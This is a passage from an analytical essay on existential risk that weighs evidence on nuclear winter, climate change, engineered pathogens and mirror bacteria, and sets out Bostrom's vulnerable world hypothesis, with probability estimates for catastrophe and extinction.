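The main scientific dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) models the smallest war in the table, in which India and Pakistan explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs each. The study came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. Earlier studies started their climate models with the soot already high in the atmosphere, whereas this one also simulated the fireball and the spread of the fire. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 km, where weather soon removes it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

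As a check, Reisner and colleagues also simulated putting 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the upper troposphere, and found changes in temperature and rainfall similar to those in earlier work. The two groups therefore broadly agree about what soot does once it is high enough. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise attributes their opposite conclusions to how they treat the source of the soot and what kind of fire they expect.

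The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a run. They added that it left out the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud, which makes a plume more buoyant. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos team reran the model with a range of fuel loads, defended their winds of 2.4 metres a second as below the firestorm threshold, and argued that a short run covers the period when the fire emits most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere. They conceded that cloud formation needed more research and that no firestorm had formed in their simulation, but argued that one was unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

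Later work has strengthened the objection about moisture. The National Academies cite several simulations in which condensing water raises a plume by several kilometres. In one of these, from *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020), halving the moisture in the air made the plume much lower, and adding fuel made it higher. Fires whose plumes rose only 2 to 4 km had a negligible effect on the climate, but more intense fires put increasing amounts of smoke into the upper troposphere.

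Historical fires are consistent with the view that local conditions matter. The firestorm after the 1943 bombing of Hamburg sent smoke to an estimated height of 9–12 km. The atomic bomb at Nagasaki burned about a quarter of the area burned at Hiroshima, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn.

Other evidence suggests that some nuclear winter models overestimate the effect. In these models, the smoke in the stratosphere is pure black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly and so rises fast and stays up longer. Smoke from the Australian wildfires behaved as if it were only about 2.5% black carbon. Smoke from burning cities would probably contain a larger share, but nobody has established how much larger. The National Academies estimate that about a quarter of the Australian smoke particles reached the stratosphere, with an uncertainty almost as large as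 the estimate.

Extending the Los Alamos result to a war between the United States and Russia would be a mistake. A commenter on the forum post *a non alarmist model of nuclear winter* observes that Los Alamos looked only at fission bombs, which are much weaker than the thermonuclear warheads in the largest arsenals. The commenter also notes that Lawrence Livermore, the other US weapons laboratory in the debate, estimated what might happen if firestorms formed, but not how likely they are to form.

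Each side has also questioned the other's motives. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, which nuclear winter would make self-defeating. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament suspected instead that nuclear winter researchers who campaign for arms control may prefer frightening results. These suspicions cannot settle how high smoke rises, but they are a reason to want independent tests.

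The National Academies committee ran no models of its own and did not take a side. It concluded that the uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next and are especially large for fires and human behaviour. It also questioned the war scenarios used in earlier research. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, and it assumed that states would use about half their stockpiles and aim mostly at targets outside cities. The case that produces 150 million tonnes of soot has 4,400 warheads hitting cities, more than all states combined had deployed in January 2026. That case is therefore close to the worst that present arsenals could do, and a real war between the United States and Russia would probably produce less soot.

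According to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, a simulated small nuclear war on that border cooled the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of about 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. The effects lasted about six years. A United Nations scientific panel will report in 2027 on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

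The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere largely determines whether a nuclear war would reach the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. Direct deaths stay below that threshold in every scenario in the table. Famine after 5 million tonnes of soot would kill about another 4% of the population, which would keep the total below the threshold, but famine after 16 million tonnes would kill about another 14%. With little soot, a war could still pass the threshold through fallout, disease and the breakdown of trade, but nobody has modelled those deaths as thoroughly as deaths from famine.

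### Why most analysts expect survivors

Killing most people is much easier than killing everyone. Xia's worst case would leave about a billion people alive. That population would have to halve about 18 times to fall below the forecasters' extinction threshold of 5,000. Famine is also unlikely to kill all the survivors, because the remaining food per person rises as the population falls. A world that had lost 90% of its harvest could still feed hundreds of millions of people. *Extinction of the human species* therefore concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

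The survivors would also be spread out. Every scenario the National Academies constructed takes place in the Northern Hemisphere, and they expect major effects on farming in temperate areas north of 30°N. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament pointed out that nobody is likely to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. In the simulations by Xia and colleagues, Australia was the main exception to mass starvation even with 150 million tonnes of soot, because its wheat harvest shrank only slightly or grew. New Zealand also suffered less than most countries. The sea would still provide some food, since the growth of marine plants, on which fish depend, fell by 37% in the worst case, far less than crops did.

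The Australian estimate is limited because it uses spring wheat to represent all wheat and relies on national averages, which hide shortages within the country. Both countries might also receive large numbers of refugees. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which frost-resistant crops could feed New Zealand's population if all trade stopped. The calculation leaves out food awaiting export, mostly dairy products and frozen meat, because it would help only temporarily.

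Food stocks could nonetheless help a small population through the coldest years. Stocks that would feed the whole world for four months could in principle feed a tenth of its people for more than three years, if the food did not spoil and they could reach it. People could also turn to resilient foods, which they can produce with little or no sunlight or in a colder climate, such as seaweed, mushrooms and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods after a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot, though it is uncertain how much industry and trade would still function. Simpler options, such as leaf concentrate, also need testing. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* screens a concentrate made from red maple leaves for toxins. Resilient foods could save very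 many lives, but humanity would not need them to survive if farming continued anywhere.

These expectations would be wrong only if the damage were severe in every refuge at once. That could happen if the cold were much deeper or longer than the models predict. The National Academies mention that snow and ice could reflect enough sunlight to prolong the cooling, perhaps into ice-age conditions. But they also note that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, so doubling the soot would not double the loss. Humans also lived through the last ice age with stone tools, although in far smaller numbers than today.

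Radiation and ultraviolet light are less well studied. Congress excluded fallout from the National Academies' review. In the simulation by the University of Exeter, about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material eventually landed in the Southern Hemisphere, so distance from the war would not give complete protection. But material spread over half the planet would not necessarily deliver a lethal dose in any given place. Smoke would also damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026) find that a small war in the tropics could destroy more ozone than a large one farther from the equator. Existing models of nuclear war also omit some chlorine reactions on smoke particles that may destroy ozone, so they could underestimate the loss.

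A nuclear war might instead lead to extinction indirectly. States could extend the fighting to the refuges, use biological weapons against a starving population, or lose control of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The survivors might also never rebuild, which would be an existential catastrophe. These routes are harder to rule out than direct extinction, but each requires a further disaster after the war.

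### Combining the estimates

Multiplying the chances in the table gives a rough range for this century. The chance of war comes from extending the superforecasters' and experts' yearly rates to the end of 2100. The chance that such a war kills a tenth of humanity is a judgement based on the dispute over soot. The low value applies if most wars stay small or put little soot into the stratosphere, and the high value if most are large and put a lot of soot there. The chance that nobody survives is also a judgement, based on less evidence.

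| By the end of 2100 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war kills at least 10 million people | 4% | 17% |
| If so, it kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 60% |
| **Chance of a nuclear global catastrophe** | **0.8%** | **10%** |
| If so, nobody survives | 0.1% | 5% |
| **Chance of extinction through nuclear war** | **0.0008%** | **0.5%** |

A 10% chance of losing a tenth or more of humanity is therefore compatible with a 0.5% chance of extinction. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median forecast of 0.074% for nuclear extinction by 2100, which is within this range, and its nuclear specialists gave 0.55%, which is just above it. Using the 1% yearly chance of full-scale war in place of the experts' figure would raise the high estimates to about 31% for catastrophe and 1.6% for extinction.

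The experts' estimate of war implies a 5% chance of extinction only if about half of all nuclear catastrophes would kill everyone. Such a high share is hard to reconcile with models in which the largest war leaves about a billion people alive. But the low estimate of extinction is less certain than it looks, because a 1-in-1,000 chance that nobody survives depends on researchers not having overlooked some lethal effect.

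Nuclear war therefore does little to threaten humanity's default-alive status this century. Being default-alive indefinitely is a more demanding standard, because states might keep large arsenals for thousands of years. A 0.5% chance of extinction by the end of 2100 is about 1 in 14,500 a year. If that rate never fell, humanity would have an even chance of destroying itself within about 10,000 years. At the low estimate, reaching an even chance would take more than 6 million years.

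## Climate change as a threat to survival

Greenhouse gases are warming the planet over decades, whereas a nuclear war could cool it within weeks. Because warming is slower, people have time to move and adapt, but it affects every region and will last for thousands of years. Warming could cause human extinction only by making every inhabited region unliveable or by setting off another disaster that killed everyone.

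### Where warming stands and where it is heading

From January to September 2026 the world was 1.47°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to The Straits Times' *This year set to be one of four hottest on record* (2026). Long-term warming, which averages out differences between years, is about 1.4°C, as Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October 2026 that they can no longer avoid exceeding that limit.

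UNEP's Emissions Gap Report 2026 projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with temperatures still rising afterwards. Warming would reach 2.6°C if countries kept their pledges for the next decade and made similar efforts later, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Emissions have not clearly begun to fall, though Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that their average growth slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016.

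The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, will publish its next report in 2028 or 2029, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. Modellers have already released the emissions scenarios for that report. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through a simple climate model that matches the IPCC's last assessment.

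| Emissions scenario | Warming by 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidly strengthened policy | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |
| Policies of 2025, unchanged | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| New high scenario: governments roll policies back | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Old high scenario, now retired | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |

Modellers dropped the old high scenario because it required far more coal than they now expect the world to burn. Solar power, wind power and batteries have become cheap, and coal use has levelled off. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference in warming between the old high scenario and current policies to real progress, and the rest exists because the old scenario was never likely.

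Calculations that stop at 2100 leave out some of the risk. If policies don't change, the chance of passing 4°C is about 3% by 2100 but 25% by 2150, and it eventually reaches about 50% if emissions continue. In the new high scenario, the chance by 2150 is about 60% for passing 4°C and roughly 20% for passing 5°C.

### Climate sensitivity and a bad case

These ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Equilibrium climate sensitivity, S, is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of its concentration. Each doubling adds about the same amount, so the long-run warming from a concentration C, measured against the pre-industrial 280 parts per million (ppm), is roughly

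ΔT = S × log₂(C/280)

The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity (S), the long-term warming from a doubling of atmospheric CO2, is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The distribution has a longer tail on the high side because feedbacks, such as changes in clouds, could amplify warming more than expected. In Hausfather's model runs, 5% of values are above 5.1°C. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a call for research on the worst cases, gives an 18% chance that S exceeds 4.5°C. This figure is hard to reconcile with Hausfather's range, since 13% of the probability would have to fall between 4.5 and 5.1°C.

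A rough calculation combines the new high scenario with a sensitivity of 5.1°C:

1. The scenario adds 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100. If 55% stays in the air and the oceans and land absorb the rest, the atmosphere gains 2,100 billion tonnes.
2. About 7.8 billion tonnes raise the concentration by 1 ppm, so it rises by about 270 ppm, from about 425 to roughly 700.
3. That is 2.5 times the pre-industrial level, or 1.32 doublings.
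4. Long-run warming is 1.32 × 5.1, or 6.7°C. With the central sensitivity of 3°C it would be 4.0°C.

Most of the difference would appear after 2100, because the oceans take centuries to warm fully. The calculation assumes the concentration stays at 700 ppm, and it omits methane and the slow melting of ice sheets. Warming would be greater if emissions continued and smaller if carbon dioxide were removed. Still, about 7°C over several centuries is a reasonable bad case for testing the proposed routes to extinction.

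### Whether the planet could become uninhabitable

In a runaway greenhouse, the oceans evaporate, the water vapour traps more heat, and the process continues until the surface is sterile. Normally a warmer planet radiates more heat to space, which restores the balance. But in a hot atmosphere full of steam, outgoing heat cannot exceed about 280 watts per square metre. A runaway requires the planet to absorb more sunlight than that, and Earth absorbs about 240. Carbon dioxide traps outgoing heat but adds no sunlight. Goldblatt and Watson, in *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012), concluded that greenhouse gases alone probably could not trigger a full runaway, even in principle. They did not rule it out completely, because scientists do not understand clouds in very hot atmospheres well.

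Earth's past supports their conclusion. In the early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, the planet was more than 10°C warmer than before industrialisation, yet the oceans did not boil away and mammals flourished. The Sun was less than 1% dimmer then than it is today.

A more plausible danger is a sudden loss of the low clouds that shade the subtropical oceans. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which these clouds break up at about 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide, adding about 8°C of warming. That threshold is very uncertain because the simulations covered only a small patch of atmosphere. In 2022 it seemed possible to approach 1,200 ppm by 2100, but the new high scenario reaches only about 700 ppm. If emissions then stayed at that scenario's final rate of 55 billion tonnes a year, and the same share remained in the air, reaching the threshold would take about another 130 years. At the central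 climate sensitivity, the carbon dioxide would then cause about 6°C of long-run warming, and the cloud loss would bring the total to about 14°C. This is the most severe case in published modelling, and human survival would depend on whether people could still live and farm near the poles.

### Heat beyond what the body can survive

People cool themselves mainly by sweating, which works less well in humid air. Scientists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Sherwood and Huber (2010) argued that nobody could survive more than about six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, even resting in the shade, because the body could no longer shed heat. They estimated that such conditions would begin to occur in a few places at about 7°C of global warming and would reach most of the regions where people now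 live at 11 to 12°C.

More recent experiments suggest that the danger starts at lower temperatures. In 2022 Vecellio and colleagues put healthy young adults in a heated chamber and raised the heat or humidity while they did light activity, until their core temperature no longer levelled off. This happened at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C in humid air, and at lower wet-bulb temperatures in hot, dry air. Older people presumably have lower limits. However, this threshold marks where the body starts to overheat, and someone who crosses it may survive for hours and can recover in a cooler place.

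Under the lower limit, far more people are in danger. Kemp and colleagues report an IPCC finding that 50 to 75% of the world's population could face life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century. They also estimate that about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by around 2070, compared with 30 million now. That estimate assumes high population growth and higher emissions than any scenario in the new set.

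Extinction would require lethal heat everywhere people could live. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that even with 20°C of warming, many coastal and some elevated areas would never pass the 35°C wet-bulb limit. Those areas would be smaller under the newer limit, but many people could shelter in cooled buildings or underground on the worst days. Heat could empty large parts of the tropics without threatening Canada, Scandinavia or Patagonia in the same way.

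### Crop failure

Heat and drought could also cause crops to fail in several major farming regions at once. The four largest maize-producing regions grow 87% of the crop. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that the yearly chance of production losses above 10% in these regions rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Losses of that kind nearly every year would raise food prices and could cause famine in countries that rely on imports.

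Crop losses from warming would still fall far short of a worldwide failure of farming. Hultgren and colleagues (2025) studied six staple crops, allowing for farmers' adaptation, and estimated that each degree of warming cuts food production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. If the loss stayed proportional, it would reach about 31% at 7°C. It might well grow faster at such temperatures, which lie beyond the range of the data. But the worst nuclear winter in the models destroys about 90% of the harvest within a few years and leaves about a billion people alive. To starve everyone, warming would have to do more damage than that, even though people would have decades to breed new crops and move farms towards the poles.

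### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in part of the climate system largely sustains itself. Kemp and colleagues are especially concerned about a tipping cascade, in which one such change makes others more likely. For example, thawing permafrost releases carbon dioxide and methane, the extra warming dries the Amazon, and the dying forest releases more carbon.

The warming that each tipping point adds limits how much a cascade could add in total. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) estimated that an abrupt collapse of northern permafrost would add 0.2 to 0.4°C to global temperature, and the loss of the whole Amazon forest about 0.2°C. Known tipping points of this kind could raise 3°C of warming to closer to 4°C, but they would not add 10°C. The breakup of low clouds is the main exception.

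Melting ice sheets could also do enormous damage over centuries or millennia. In modelling that Kemp and colleagues cite, about 2°C of warming commits the West Antarctic ice sheet to irreversible loss, and 6 to 9°C could eventually raise the sea by more than 40 metres as East Antarctica melts. That rise would submerge many of the world's largest cities, but most land would remain above water.

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Fresh water from rain and melting ice makes the surface less dense and could stop the sinking. In its last assessment, the IPCC concluded with medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined the models that run beyond 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of runs with high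 emissions and 37% of those with intermediate emissions. A shutdown would make northern European winters much colder and shift the tropical rains on which hundreds of millions of farmers depend. This could cause a global catastrophe, particularly if harvests were already poor. But humans survived several sharp weakenings of the circulation during the last ice age, when they had neither farms nor stored grain.

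### War, state failure and weaker recovery

Warming might be more dangerous through its effects on politics. Kemp and colleagues compared a map of future extreme heat with a ranking of unstable states and found a striking overlap. They also marked the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. They worry that food shortages, migration and financial losses could hit many countries at once and combine into a wider breakdown, as bank failures did in 2007–08. They acknowledge that the link between climate and conflict is complicated. It seems strongest where ethnic conflict already exists.

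The added risk can be estimated roughly from the figures for nuclear war, which put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.0008% and 0.5%. If warming made such a war a fifth more likely, it would add between about 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 1,000 to the chance of extinction. The increase of a fifth is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how warming affects the chance of nuclear war. Many forecasters also take climate into account when they estimate the risk of war, so adding a separate climate risk to their figures would partly count it twice.

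Climate change could also make another disaster harder to survive. Kemp and colleagues call this latent risk, meaning a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. For example, if governments were cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, a pandemic or war could stop the flights. The particles would fall out within a few years, and the warming they had masked would return quickly while survivors were trying to restore their farms. Kemp and colleagues consider this "termination shock" the largest danger of such schemes. It would severely test a damaged civilisation's ability to recover, but the survivors would still have the cooler regions described above.

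### The dispute over "Climate Endgame"

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues argue that scientists have studied warming of 3°C or more too little given its likelihood, partly because the Paris targets drew attention to 1.5 and 2°C and partly because researchers fear sounding alarmist. They propose research on long-term extremes, mass deaths, the fragility of societies and how climate interacts with other threats, and ask the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. They set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of 25% of humanity, much higher than the usual 10%, and do not estimate the chance of extinction.

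In the main published criticism, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) accepted that such research is worthwhile but denied that scientists neglect extreme scenarios. They counted the scenarios named in recent IPCC reports on impacts and found that the most extreme ones made up about half of all mentions. They considered those scenarios implausible, along with the slightly lower one behind the estimate of 2 billion people in extreme heat. They also warned that fear of catastrophe can produce bad policy, as when predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy.

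Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, argued that high warming does not require high emissions, because a sensitive climate, or moderate emissions that continue for longer, could produce the same temperatures as the extreme scenarios. They added that even modest warming could be catastrophic if societies were fragile, and listed five layers at which things could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, impacts, social fragility and human reactions. If each layer independently had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall risk would be about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵).

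That calculation is weak evidence. The 99% is an assumption, and the multiplication treats a failure at any one layer as enough for catastrophe. But high emissions kill few people unless the climate responds and societies fail to cope. If catastrophe required independent failures at all five layers, a 1% chance of failure at each would give a risk of 1 in 10 billion. The real risk must lie between these two results because the layers influence one another. The calculation also concerns catastrophe rather than extinction.

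Later work partly supports each side. Modellers have dropped the extreme emissions scenarios, as Burgess and colleagues wanted. But the 25% chance of passing 4°C by 2150 under unchanged policies shows that high warming is possible without extreme emissions, and supports the case for studying the period after 2100.

### Extinction is unlikely, but the harm is enormous

Two writers who looked for ways warming could end humanity found the risk low. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. John Halstead, in the report *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

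Halstead's figure fits the evidence on heat, crops and tipping points, but a number that small is justified only if the models haven't missed something. One reason for doubt is that scientists poorly understand how clouds behave at high temperatures. Ord's figure is a safer upper estimate for this century because it leaves room for such errors and for indirect effects. Even a 1 in 1,000 risk from climate change would barely affect whether humanity is default-alive in the this-century sense. The hazard should eventually fall, though perhaps only after thousands of years, because fossil fuels are finite and the extra carbon dioxide slowly leaves the air. Climate change therefore also matters less for the indefinite sense than a threat that never goes away.

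Climate change could kill an enormous number of people even if the risk of extinction is very low. *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates that warming of about 4°C by 2100 would cause 83 million additional deaths this century, mostly from heat. That is more than the Second World War killed, but it is only about 1% of the present population, spread over 80 years, which is well below the threshold for a global catastrophe. The estimate excludes deaths from war and most deaths from hunger. Qazinform's *2026 set to rank among 4 warmest years on record, WMO says* (2026) reports preliminary figures of more than 30,000 excess deaths in Europe from heatwaves, droughts and wildfires so far in 2026.

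Economists' estimates of the income lost to climate change vary widely. Burgess and colleagues cite projections that 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming would reduce global output in 2100 by about 2 to 15%. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, a 2024 working paper by Bilal and Känzig, estimates that one additional degree lowers world output by 12%, about six times as much as earlier studies suggested. A loss on that scale could still leave the average person richer in 2100 than today, since Burgess and colleagues expect income per person to more than double in most countries even on pessimistic assumptions about growth. But the worst losses don't show up in averages. Whole nations could lose their land this century even if humanity as a whole comfortably survives. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports a UN warning that "the collapse of habitability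 has already begun" on low-lying islands.

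## Engineered pathogens and inventions still to come

Nuclear war and climate change would probably leave survivors, because some regions would escape the worst of the damage. An infectious disease could reach people almost anywhere, and someone could try to engineer one that overcomes whatever normally ends an epidemic. Only a state can build thousands of nuclear warheads, but advances in biotechnology may eventually let a small group kill on a similar scale. This is why many people who expect humanity to survive a nuclear war still doubt that it is default-alive.

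### Natural and engineered pandemics

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host is a side effect. A strain that kills its hosts before they can infect others spreads less, which often limits how deadly a disease becomes. Someone designing a pathogen could ignore that limit and try to combine traits that rarely occur together in nature. In *ASI existential risk* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) points out that each of the most dangerous traits already exists in some known virus, and that scientists are gradually getting better at engineering combinations of them. Nobody knows whether one virus could have them all. A designed pathogen would also keep evolving after release, and milder strains might displace it.

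Killing everyone would be extremely hard. A disease that infected every person on Earth and killed 99% of them would leave 82 million people alive. To bring the population below the extinction threshold of 5,000, it would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million.

People's immune systems vary, so even a very deadly disease usually spares some of those it infects. In the best-known example, Australian scientists released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control wild rabbits, and it killed more than 99% of those infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become common and the rabbits were evolving resistance. This is only partly reassuring, because another strain, which Nielsen cites, kills nearly 100% of infected European rabbits.

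Many people would also avoid infection. In the simplest model of an epidemic, a disease that each carrier initially passes to three others misses about 6% of the population, or roughly 490 million people today, even if nobody takes precautions. In practice people stay at home and close borders once they see others dying. American Samoa kept out the 1918 influenza by quarantining ships, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Remote islands, polar research stations and isolated tribes would have similar advantages.

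These barriers would be weaker against a deliberate attack, because an attacker could plan around them and try more than once. A disease that spread widely before anyone noticed would leave people less time to isolate. Nielsen adds that survivors of a pandemic that killed 50% or 90% of humanity would face failing infrastructure and war. An engineered pandemic is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than extinction, but forecasters disagree widely about the chance of either.

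Pathogens could also escape from laboratories by accident. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, often to learn which natural strains might become dangerous. In July 2026 the White House's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ended federal funding for seven kinds of this research, including work that makes an agent spread more easily and work that recreates an extinct one. Scientists who fail to report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But stopping privately funded research would require new legislation, and other countries set their own rules.

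Some scientists doubt the policy will work as intended. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, said it could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), experts warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks.

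### Mirror bacteria

An organism that could live outside its hosts might threaten even isolated survivors. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth mostly uses only one, with right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists warned against doing so in the journal *Science*. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal but changed their minds while preparing a 299-page technical report on the risks.

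The danger arises because living things recognise molecules largely by shape. Immune systems, most medicines and the natural predators of bacteria work on the natural forms of molecules. Mirror bacteria could therefore evade them, spread through the biosphere and do irreversible harm to people, animals and plants, according to RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026). If that happened, even an island that admitted no ships might lose its crops.

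The prediction could be wrong, since nobody has studied a mirror cell. *Biological risk from the mirror world* acknowledges that mirror bacteria might pose little or no threat. They would be able to use fewer of the nutrients around them than ordinary bacteria can. British scientific advisers said that a reversed structure might hide a bacterium from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. One critic told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that the warning included too little about how the immune system could respond and which existing drugs might help.

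There is still time to settle some of these questions. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that researchers estimate creating mirror microbes would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. But scientists have already built several of the necessary parts, and UN advisers warned in March 2026 that further progress could make the work cheaper and open it to more people, according to BBC Science Focus. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants international safeguards in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

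Governments have done less than scientific bodies have asked for. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but in September 虎嗅网 reported that no government had banned the work by law. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting now on legislation and treaties, because they take years, and relying on countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

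Mirror life should be easier to prevent than most dangerous inventions. Mirror bacteria do not exist yet and seem to offer few benefits, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes. By contrast, states already had nuclear weapons, and gained a strategic advantage from them, when experts raised the alarm. Wain-Hobson reports in *More tedium to call out* that even Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, two prominent defenders of gain-of-function research, have concluded that the risks of mirror life far outweigh any benefits. An equally dangerous invention that was cheap and useful would be much harder to stop.

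### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if someone made such an invention. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy, and it has no way to un-invent a technology.

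Bostrom illustrates the danger with an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead make one from glass, metal and a battery. If a government tried to suppress the physics, scientists elsewhere would rediscover it, and if it confiscated glass and batteries, people would hide some. Sooner or later somebody would use a bomb out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion, and many cities would be destroyed. Before physicists worked out the details, nobody could have known that bombs would be hard to make.

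The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly all serious crimes in advance.
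- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He distinguishes four ways in which an invention could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
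| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups | Home-made nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up | A climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions cause 15 or 20°C of warming |
| 0 | An invention has a hidden risk that its users do not foresee | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet |

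Careful experts can miss hidden risks. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. If the atmosphere had been able to burn, and scientists had made an equally serious mistake in 1945, the test would have ended life on Earth.

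Engineered pathogens could make mass destruction easy. Bostrom considers what a semi-skilled team of five could make in a year. If such a team could make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape, but if it could make a biological agent capable of killing billions, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

The number of people capable of an attack matters as much as their motives. Suppose one capable person in a million would carry out an attack in any given year. If 1,000 people were capable, there would be about one attack every thousand years. If 10 million were, there would be about ten a year, even if people's motives had not changed.

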